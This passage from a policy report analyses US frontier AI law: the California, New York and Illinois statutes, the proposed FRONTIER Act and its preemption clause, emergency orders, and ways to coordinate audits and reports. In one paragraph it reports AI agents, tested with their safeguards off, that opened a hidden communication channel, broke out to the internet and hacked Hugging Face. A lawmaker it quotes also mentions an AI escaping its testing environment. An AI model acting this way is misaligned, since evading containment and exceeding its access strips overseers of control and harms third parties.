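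Critics reply that lawsuits are a poor way to make national policy. A legislature can hold hearings and write one rule for every company, while an attorney general chooses a defendant and negotiates in private. Levy reported that OpenAI has asked for policies that apply "to the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI has an obvious interest in shifting attention to its competitors, but it is right that a settlement with one company leaves the same practice legal, or at least unpunished, at others.

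The choice of defendant may also be political. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), while 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate federal scrutiny. A company facing one of these cases cannot easily tell whether changing its conduct would end the case, though none of this shows that the claims are false.

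Courts have dealt with a similar dispute in computer security. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to sue the hotel company Wyndham for unfairness after hackers stole customers' card details, although the agency had no detailed rule on hotel data security. Three years later another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a "reasonable" security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. Regulators can therefore act without a detailed rule, but their orders must tell the company clearly what to do.

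That distinction suggests that consumer law is well suited to policing false claims about frontier AI, because a court can compare what a company promised with what it did, but much less suited to deciding how safe a model should be. Arkansas wants to ban self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. The LabMD ruling doesn't bind an Arkansas court, but a judge there would face the same problem, because there is no agreed test for whether a model meets that condition.

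## Would a single federal law remove the incoherence?

A federal law could create a single set of duties to replace most of the frontier AI paperwork that California, New York and Illinois require. Supporters have tried and failed several times since 2025 to get one through Congress. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave consumer lawsuits, securities rules and European law in place, and its wording leaves unclear whether it would override the three state laws.

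### The moratorium and the 2026 defence bill

The first attempt would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on most state and local AI laws to a large tax and spending bill, according to Courier Newsroom. Senate supporters then made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money, and two senators negotiated a five-year version that quickly collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

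Supporters next tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump backed the idea, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December because members of both parties resisted it, MeriTalk reported. The morning after the text came out, Trump announced he would sign an executive order creating "one rulebook" for AI, according to StateScoop.

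### What the executive order has produced

An executive order can't override a state statute, so Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told federal agencies to look for other ways to override one. The main source for the results is Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Part of the order | Purpose | Result by late November 2026 |
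|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Challenge state AI laws in court | The Justice Department joined a case against Colorado, which replaced its law before any court ruled |
| Broadband funding | Deny some federal money to states with "onerous" AI laws | New York and Illinois still completed their frontier AI laws, in March and July 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law overrides state AI laws | A proposed policy statement in July 2026 |
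| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national reporting standard for AI | No FCC standard among the main preemption attempts that Broadband Breakfast listed |

xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notices to consumers. The lawsuit may have encouraged the change, but Colorado's legislators had postponed the original law before xAI sued. Because no court ruled, the case gives developers no precedent to use against the frontier AI laws.

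The FTC voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on its proposed statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC has the better argument about the statement itself, because a policy statement only explains how an agency reads a law, and courts can read the law differently. The theory also has little to do with frontier AI, because the order called for the FTC to consider state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs, while the three frontier laws require them to publish documents and report incidents.

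Informal pressure may have achieved more. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, sponsored a frontier AI bill that died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill might have failed anyway. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator, so opposing the White House on this issue did not end his career.

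### Could courts strike down the state laws?

The order also directed the task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not burden that trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts nearly always strike down a law that favours local businesses over outsiders, but they strike down one that treats both alike only if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits.

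Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz applied this test to AI in a September 2025 paper, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They argue that some state AI laws would impose large costs on out-of-state developers for small local benefits. They say states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave regulation of the national market for models to Congress. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in the outcome. Thierer, an analyst who favours a national framework, cited the paper in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee.

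The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, and nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. Producers argued that the law in effect controlled farming across the country. The justices unanimously rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because of its effects elsewhere, and they upheld the dismissal of the producers' case by 5 votes to 4.

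The decision doesn't protect every state AI law. Six of the nine justices accepted that courts can weigh an economic burden against nonmonetary benefits, and five thought the producers had described a substantial burden. A developer could also argue that its position is worse than a farmer's. A farm can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but training a separate frontier model for each state would be extremely expensive.

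That point is weak against the three frontier laws, which mostly require companies to write things down, publish them and follow them, though it would be a serious objection to a state law that dictated how to train a model. The three laws also don't favour local firms, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. A constitutional challenge could succeed against some future state law, but it is an unreliable way to remove these three.

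### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption with federal rules. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would have barred state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year.

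The federal duties covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. IVOs are licensed private experts who judge whether a developer controls its risks. IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that the agency overseeing them would have received $100 million a year but could not have vetoed a model's release.

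Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. A safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Limiting preemption to three years was a compromise, but a developer planning products for 2030 would not have known which rules to expect, because state laws could have returned if Congress had let the preemption expire.

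### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In July the sponsors put the frontier AI provisions into a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The duties in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grow with company size, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new frontier model, and incident reports |
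| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | A published framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Continuous assessment by an IVO |

Under the state laws, a developer is large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so the federal bill would classify some companies differently. A start-up that had revenue of $30 million a year and spent $1.5 billion on development over three years would be large only under the federal bill. A company that had revenue of $600 million a year and spent $800 million on development over the same period would be large only under state law, and it would no longer have to publish a framework if the bill replaced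 the state laws.

#### The new Under Secretary

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. This official would have to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The states now let developers write these frameworks largely as they choose. The official would also license IVOs and receive the reports that now go to state offices.

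The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. This is a serious limitation, because some models at the frontier already fall below it, and only Congress could extend the law to them.

#### Incidents and confidential releases

The bill would close one of the largest gaps in the state laws by making unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, a critical safety incident even if nobody was injured. A developer that discovered the theft of its weights would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary.

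The bill would also resolve a possible conflict between public reports and secret government reviews. State law can require a report as soon as a developer gives a model to trusted partners. The bill would let the developer postpone publication if those partners have agreed to confidentiality for security reasons and the developer first sends the report to the Under Secretary. The public would get the report when general release began.

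A developer that redacted any published document would have to send the full version to the Under Secretary, who could then check whether national security required the redaction. State officials currently struggle to do this.

#### Two kinds of outside review

The yearly compliance audit closely follows the Illinois model, including the rules on note-taking and financial interests. The auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework.

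The IVO would assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. It would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO another seven to say whether those plans are adequate. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days.

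For this purpose, the bill treats mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives verifiers a standard, which the Illinois audit lacks, but the standard is loose. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass. Many people would consider that an unacceptable risk, especially since the developer would keep much of the benefit while strangers bore much of the harm.

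An unfavourable assessment would not stop a release. The bill would fine a very large developer for refusing the IVO access or failing to answer its report, but it does not list failing to make the recommended changes as a violation. The Under Secretary might be able to add a duty to make them by rule. The IVO would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

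Licensed IVOs would also be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity might attract verifiers to a market that has few of them, but it would leave the Under Secretary's power to revoke a licence as the main check on careless work.

#### State attorneys general

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and assessments. Those who did could sue a developer that broke the federal law for up to $1 million per violation per day. A report 30 days late could cost $30 million, ten times the combined maximum for a first violation in California, New York and Illinois.

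A state would have to notify the federal government before suing, if feasible, and the U.S. Attorney General could join the case. If the U.S. Attorney General sued separately over the same violation, the state case would pause until the federal one ended. But the bill doesn't address what happens if several states sue over one violation and the federal government does nothing. The bill would also give attorneys general in states without frontier AI laws, such as Arkansas, a new federal law to enforce.

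### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would create one procedure for restricting a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. Only the Secretary of Commerce could use it, in three stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
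2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer met its stated conditions. A developer that disobeyed the order could have to pay $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed it could go to prison for up to ten years.

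An order under the bill would differ considerably from the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. It would have to describe the danger, state the preliminary basis for acting and say what would end the restriction. Commerce would also have to send a copy to Congress within three days. The public would see only final orders, so an action like the June directive could still begin in secret.

The procedure would not necessarily be faster. Commerce lifted its actual restrictions after 18 days, but a provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July. Even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day, Commerce could have taken until 12 July to decide, and the order could have run for another week. Courts could have reviewed the order only on constitutional grounds.

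Under the bill, the federal government, including the president, could use only this procedure to limit a frontier model wholly or substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed for that reason in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. Export controls on other grounds would remain. Commerce could justify a restriction as limiting foreign access to controlled technology, without claiming an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could dispute whether that was the real reason, but much of the evidence might be classified.

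Informal requests are even harder for a federal law to address. A law making requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 unenforceable would change little, since OpenAI was already free to refuse. A company that fears retaliation is also unlikely to sue over a request it has agreed to follow.

### Does the preemption clause reach existing state laws?

Under the bill, states could not "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The bill does not define "new", which has at least three plausible meanings.

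If "new" refers to time, the clause blocks only obligations that a state creates after the federal law takes effect. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act would all survive, and developers would face four sets of frontier AI rules. If "new" means additional to the federal requirements, states could keep duties that match federal ones but not add to them. For example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but a state could not shorten the deadline to 24 hours. If "new" covers any state duty that Congress did not impose, all three laws would lose their main provisions.

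The sponsors intended the broadest effect. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "enforce" also supports that reading, since a state enforces laws it already has. But a state could argue that legislators who wanted to displace existing laws had no reason to write "new", and a court would give more weight to the text than to a summary. As drafted, the clause could produce years of litigation about whether existing laws still apply, and deleting "new" would remove most of the doubt.

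The preemption clause also has no separate start date, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to create a system for receiving incident reports. If the clause applied to existing state laws, California would lose its framework and incident rules before the federal replacements were in place. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until each federal duty began.

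The clause also covers state rules on incidents involving any "AI model", while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. If a thief copied the weights of a very capable model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the developer would have no federal duty to report it, and a state could not pass a new law requiring a report. It is less clear whether the clause covers state rules on disclosing the risks of smaller models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models.

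A federal clause that preempted state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reports might remove states' mildest rules while leaving them the power to impose much harsher ones. For example, a state ban on releasing any model able to help a novice make a biological weapon would not regulate any of those three subjects. A developer could argue that the ban obstructed Congress's purpose, but the clause itself doesn't mention such a law.

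### Which overlaps would end?

The table applies the two most different readings of "new" to a large frontier developer that operates in all three states.

| Duty | If existing state duties fall | If the clause blocks only later laws |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | One federal law | One federal and three state laws |
| Critical safety incident report | The Under Secretary, who shares it with states that opt in | The Under Secretary and four state recipients |
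| Internal-use summaries, if quarterly | 4 a year | 16 a year |
| Compliance audit | Federal audit | Federal and Illinois audits |

Under the second reading, the federal law would increase duplication, although the state laws' interoperability clauses might let developers use some federal reports to meet state requirements.

Several state obligations would survive under either reading of the clause. California and Illinois could keep their whistleblower protections, which fall outside the three areas. The FRONTIER Act drops the June draft's whistleblower provisions, so it would give employees in New York no new whistleblower protection. New York and Illinois might also keep their ownership filings, though a developer could argue that the clause covers them as a form of registration.

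General consumer law would also remain in force, because the bill protects laws that do not target AI developers. The nine state lawsuits against OpenAI could continue. A developer would still report material incidents to investors, and cyberattacks to CISA once the rule takes effect. It would also still report serious incidents in Europe to the EU AI Office, because Congress cannot preempt European law.

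The bill would create some overlap of its own. A very large developer would need both a yearly audit and an IVO assessment at least every six months, which means at least three reports a year. Both reviewers would examine the same framework to answer different questions, but the bill doesn't require them to share evidence or coordinate their visits.

Two federal bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, already have a role in testing frontier models, and the Under Secretary would be a third. The bill does not assign CAISI a role or require the Under Secretary to accept its test results. A model could go through a confidential federal review and then have to repeat many of the same tests for an IVO.

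### Developing a model and deploying it

The bill is meant to separate rules for people who make models from rules for people who use them. States could still regulate deployers and users through consumer, civil rights and privacy law, as long as they imposed no substantive obligations on developers about a model's development, training, evaluation or release. States could also protect minors and set terms for their own purchases of AI.

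The line between regulating AI development and regulating AI services is blurred, partly because the largest developers do both kinds of work, as OpenAI does when it trains its models and runs ChatGPT. Suppose a state requires every company that offers medical advice through a chatbot to keep dangerous dosage errors below 1 percent. The rule regulates a service, but OpenAI might have to retrain or retest its model to comply, so it could argue that the state had regulated development. A hospital that ran the same chatbot could not make that argument as easily, even though it would be less able to correct the model.

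The definition of a developer is also broad, covering any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, even for internal use, unless it is solely a deployer. A hospital that adjusts a downloaded model with its own records has trained a model, so it may be a developer. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the exceptions for privacy and civil rights law would hold if courts read "developer" this broadly.

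The preemption clause is limited to catastrophic risk, which a state rule on dosage errors probably doesn't concern, so the clause would not block that rule whoever counted as the developer. Who counts as the developer would matter much more under a broader law like the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development generally. Any bill that preempts state laws by stage of production will have difficulty separating the stages, because changing how a service behaves often requires changing the model.

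### Who supports a federal law?

In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill's six sponsors, three from each party, mostly defend it as a replacement for a patchwork of state laws. Obernolte wants "clear rules of the road", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". Only three states have frontier AI laws, and their texts nearly match, so "fifty-state" is an exaggeration. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, gives a stronger reason. She says that incidents like the recent escape of an AI system from its developer's testing environment shouldn't be kept secret. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the bill imperfect but wants something that can pass.

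Many state officials in both parties oppose losing their authority. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general signed a letter against the ten-year moratorium. Fiefia's experience in Utah shows that some Republican legislators also want frontier AI rules of their own. A right to receive federal reports and sue under federal law would give attorneys general something in return for their lost authority, but not state legislators.

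EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". His objection is to preemption by executive action, so a federal statute would resolve it. EPIC also objects to the substance of the White House's March 2026 proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which it described as weak on protection. Unions and consumer advocates objected to the June draft, which was much broader than the FRONTIER Act, so some of their objections may not apply to the Act.

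Industry groups generally want one national law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association makes that case in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers have differed over how to achieve that. OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws in March 2025. Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on those laws as too blunt and called for a federal transparency standard. Both statements came before the FRONTIER Act, which offers developers more uniformity than the present system but comes with heavier audits and much larger fines.

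### Where the bill stands after the 2026 elections

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

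Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Smith expects the patchwork to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can veto any bill he considers too strict, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a law probably needs support from both parties.

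Trahan is already changing the terms. On 19 November she published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. Under a floor, the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Minimum wages work this way, and it is easy to tell which of two wages is higher.

AI rules are harder to rank by how protective they are. Suppose federal law requires developers to report any theft of model weights within 72 hours, and a state requires a report within 24 hours but only if the theft injures someone. The state law has a shorter deadline but covers fewer thefts, so neither law is more protective in every respect. A careful developer would follow both until a court decided. A federal floor would preserve state experiments but give up much of the uniformity promised in the July bill. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by comparing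 individual duties instead of whole laws and by naming one official to decide which state duties survive.

Supporters of preemption could still use the 2027 defence bill, since Congress has to finish it in the last weeks of the session. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and its announcement doesn't mention state AI laws. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, covering subjects from military construction to forests, and none of their titles refers to AI preemption. The titles don't rule out a preemption clause, which could take up a few lines in the division called "Other Matters".

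## Which designs coordinate regulators without displacing them?

Regulators in banking, medical devices and securities also have authority over the same companies, and they have found ways to share forms, audits and inspections. Officials could adapt most of these methods to frontier AI, some without waiting for Congress. However, the methods mainly reduce repeated work. If a company cannot obey one order without violating another, it needs a rule for which order comes first, or legal protection until a court decides.

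### When a federal standard satisfies state law

The California, New York and Illinois laws already coordinate with federal rules through an interoperability clause. Once a state agency has recognised a federal law, regulation or guidance document, a developer can declare that it will follow that standard instead of the state rule. A developer that then breaks the federal standard violates state law.

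The table compares the clauses in the California Legislature's text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's text.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agency have to recognise a qualifying standard? | No, it "may" | No, it "may" | Yes, it "shall" |
| What must the federal standard require? | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports and independent audits |
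| Which state duties can it replace? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole Act |
| Does the state still get a copy of each report? | No | Yes | No |

The scope of the Illinois clause is uncertain. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes it as covering frameworks and audits as well as incident reports. The clause's wording is broader, because a developer that meets the federal standard complies "with this Act", which could include the whistleblower and ownership rules even if the federal standard covered neither. The state could reply that a developer complies only "to the extent" that the federal standard addresses the same duty.

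Illinois also requires a federal standard to include an audit of incident reporting, while the Illinois audit covers a different section of the Act. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit word for word might therefore fail the Illinois test. The FRONTIER Act's audit closely follows the Illinois model and could have this problem.

No state appears to have recognised a federal standard. In September 2026 Morrison Foerster still treated recognition as a future step. Only California's law was in force, and there was no obvious federal standard to recognise. The Illinois agency has been instructed to recognise one, but can't do so until a suitable standard appears.

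Voluntary federal standards can qualify, since all three clauses accept guidance documents. If a developer chose to follow federal guidance that a state had recognised, state law would make that guidance binding on the developer. But the White House's 2026 framework for reviewing new models is a poor candidate because its known contents concern reviews before release, not incident reports, and the government has refused to publish it.

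The secrecy would make the framework harder for states to recognise, enforce and monitor. The California and New York agencies can recognise a standard only by adopting a regulation, which normally means publishing a proposal and inviting comments, so they would have to defend a document that the public couldn't read. If a developer broke the framework, a state court would need the text to decide whether the developer had also violated state law. Both states must withdraw recognition from a standard that no longer qualifies, but federal officials could weaken the framework without the states noticing.

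A developer might decline to use the clause even if a good standard existed. Suppose a federal rule required incident reports within 24 hours and New York had recognised it. A developer that reported after 48 hours would meet New York's ordinary 72-hour deadline, but it would violate New York law if it had elected to follow the federal rule. Electing the federal rule would save the developer a form but shorten its deadline by two days. The benefit could be much larger in Illinois, where the clause might spare the company a second yearly audit.

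The clauses may also protect the state laws in court. Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses make judges less likely to find that a future federal law displaces state law by implication, because a developer could satisfy both by following the federal rules. That would help Illinois most. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, thinks the Illinois Act may be more exposed to a federal challenge than the other two because of its audit requirement.

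### One report for several agencies

The three states could share a reporting portal fairly easily, since their incident forms must collect the same four items. State financial regulators have run a shared licensing system since 2008, in which a company keeps one record and each state uses it to make its own decision. With a similar portal for frontier AI, a developer could submit its summaries of risk from internal use in four filings a year instead of 12.

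*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. The idea suits New York because its frontier AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. Using an existing platform would also avoid the long process of building a secure system and persuading each state to trust it.

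Narayan uses an incident from July 2026 to show why the reports matter. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of AI agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face. State law requires a public transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so a confidential summary may be the only document officials receive about the dangers of a model like this one.

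New York's law supports the proposal better than California's or Illinois's. Its office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". California and Illinois let officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, which most naturally means agencies of the same state. Neither law similarly permits sharing internal-use summaries. So New York could send its reports to the other two states without new legislation, but would receive much less in return.

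Sharing reports could also weaken confidentiality. The New York Act exempts the copies its office sends out from New York's public records law, but a copy held by California falls under California's law, whose exemption covers incident reports that developers submitted to California's own office. Other exemptions might protect a copy from New York, but officials should settle whether they do before sending one. A shared portal would be an attractive target for hackers, since one break-in could expose the weaknesses of every major developer.

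A portal does not remove differences in what a developer must report. If thieves copied a model's weights and injured nobody, the developer would still not have to file the states' form.

### One audit for several regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets one audit of a manufacturer serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The regulators started a trial in 2014 and moved to full operation in 2017. Private firms approved by the regulators carry out the audits. They check the manufacturer against ISO 13485, an international standard for its industry, and any extra rules in the countries where it sells. Auditors grade each failure on the same scale from 1 to 5, and they must alert the regulators within five working days if they find a failure of the highest grade.

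Each regulator still decides what to do with the results, and no country gave up its power to keep a dangerous device off the market. Canada has required this audit since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of a routine inspection but can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem.

This arrangement reduces duplication. It also makes differences between countries' rules less burdensome, because the auditor can check one country's extra rule during the same visit. However, small manufacturers complained about the cost when Canada made the audit compulsory. An auditor's mistake can also mislead all five regulators at once, so each has good reason to keep the right to inspect.

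Frontier AI regulators lack the detailed common standard that medical device regulators had before they combined their audits. An AI auditor mostly checks a developer against the developer's own promises, so two auditors could reach different results even if they used the same grading scale.

The states may also disagree about who can conduct audits. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and independent but doesn't license them, and California will require some AI auditors to register. A proposed second version of New York's law would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, according to *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). If New York accepted only its own licensees, a developer whose Illinois auditor lacked a New York licence would need a second auditor to examine the same controls. Each state could avoid this by accepting the others'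 licences, which would be much easier to write into the laws now than after each state has its own licensed firms to protect.

### Joint examinations with one state in charge

State bank regulators offer the closest American precedent. Companies that move money for customers, such as payment apps, need licences in nearly every state, and each state used to examine them separately. In 2018 Illinois and six other states agreed to accept one another's reviews of key parts of a licence application, including cybersecurity, the business plan and background checks (Socknat and Valerio 2018).

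In 2020 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state financial regulators, extended the idea from licences to examinations. CSBS's *State Regulators Roll Out One Company, One Exam for Nationwide Payments Firms* lists 78 companies as eligible because each operated in at least 40 states. Together the companies moved more than $1 trillion a year. In 2021 each would have one examination intended to satisfy every state. One state leads the examination and oversees examiners from several others, according to ICBA's *Large payments companies move to single exam* (2021). The remaining states can join in, use the findings for their own work or accept the result.

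The programme seems to have lasted. CSBS's *Large Fintechs and Other Payments Companies Move to a Single Exam* (2021) counted 13 examinations finished or under way in the first quarter. At that rate the states would have reached 52 companies in the year, short of their goal of examining every company. CSBS's *Enabling State Coordination* later counted 58 examinations completed or scheduled in one year, and the states have started a similar programme for the largest mortgage companies outside the banking system. These figures don't show how many hours the companies saved, or whether joint teams found more problems than separate ones would have.

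CSBS also had a reason to present the programme favourably. Ballard Spahr's *State Bank Regulators Launch Single-Exam Plan For Multistate Money Transmitters* (2020) notes that the programme followed a federal proposal for a national payments charter, which threatened the states' role. That pressure may have helped the programme, because state officials had to show that they could supervise a national company efficiently. Federal attempts to override state AI laws could have a similar effect.

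Joint examination would suit frontier AI because state offices are small and few people understand the models. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November the office had opened registration for developers, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). If California, New York and Illinois each needed four specialists but could share a team of six, joint examination would halve the number of specialists required.

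A bank regulator can enter a company and examine it, whereas the three frontier AI laws mainly let state agencies receive and review documents. Under these laws, a lead state could organise a joint review of the reports and agree with the other states on what the common definitions mean, but examining a developer would require new legislation or the developer's consent. Fox-Sowell reports that the New York proposal would give regulators more authority to scrutinise model development. New York could therefore become the natural lead state.

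The choice of lead state matters because every other state could end up relying on a weak examination. California knows the industry best, but it also depends most on the industry's jobs and taxes. Rotating the lead would reduce that danger. Any state's attorney general could still sue, because an examination agreement among agencies doesn't bind the officials who enforce the law.

### A limit of two standards

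Congress took another approach to car pollution in 1967, when it barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but made an exception for California, which had regulated emissions before the federal government did. California can set stricter standards if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt standards identical to California's. A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of rules, no matter how many states want stricter ones.

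A limit on the number of separate sets of rules becomes more useful as more states legislate, because a company subject to n sets has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check for conflicts. Three state laws make three pairs and ten would make 45, while a limit of two sets leaves one pair. More than a dozen states have adopted California's car standards, so the limit there has led states to act together without preventing them from acting.

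Its weakness is that the second standard depends on federal permission. The agency refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas rules in 2008 and granted it in 2009. The first Trump administration withdrew a later waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling three more waivers, and California sued. Carmakers faced at most two standards, but they plan models years ahead and often couldn't tell whether both would survive.

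For frontier AI, Congress would have to choose which state could depart from the federal rules. If it chose California, Illinois's audit requirement would disappear unless California or Congress adopted one. The comparison with cars is also limited, because a manufacturer can build two versions of a car but a developer can't afford to train a frontier model twice. A developer could easily follow two sets of disclosure rules, but following two sets of training rules could cost almost as much as following many, because a single model would have to meet both.

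### National rules, with fraud left to the states

US securities law divides authority between federal and state regulators by type of power. Companies selling shares once had to satisfy state regulators as well as the Securities and Exchange Commission, and some states judged whether an investment was good enough for their residents. Massachusetts barred the sale of Apple's 1980 share offering to its residents because its regulators considered the shares too risky. In 1996 Congress ended state registration and review for shares listed on the main national exchanges. The states kept their power to investigate and punish fraud, and they could still charge fees and collect copies of some federal filings.

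The federal government would likewise decide what a frontier developer must publish, which would end duplicate filings. State attorneys general could still sue developers for false claims in those publications, the task that consumer law is best suited to.

The fraud power turned out to be broader than it sounds, because an investigation that started in one state changed how the whole industry worked. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, accused Merrill Lynch of publishing dishonest investment research to win business from the companies it covered. The firm paid $100 million. A year later ten large firms agreed with federal and state authorities to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate their researchers from their investment bankers. Spitzer's supporters could argue that federal regulators had missed the problem for years.

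The same thing could happen in AI, since Arkansas's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety claims also asks a court to restrict how the company tests its most advanced models. Congress could let states sue but limit the remedies they can obtain. A state court could then order a developer to pay penalties and correct a false statement, but only a federal body could set conditions for releasing a model. That would preserve uniform rules, but states would depend on federal officials to act on what a lawsuit uncovered.

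### Can states converge by copying one another?

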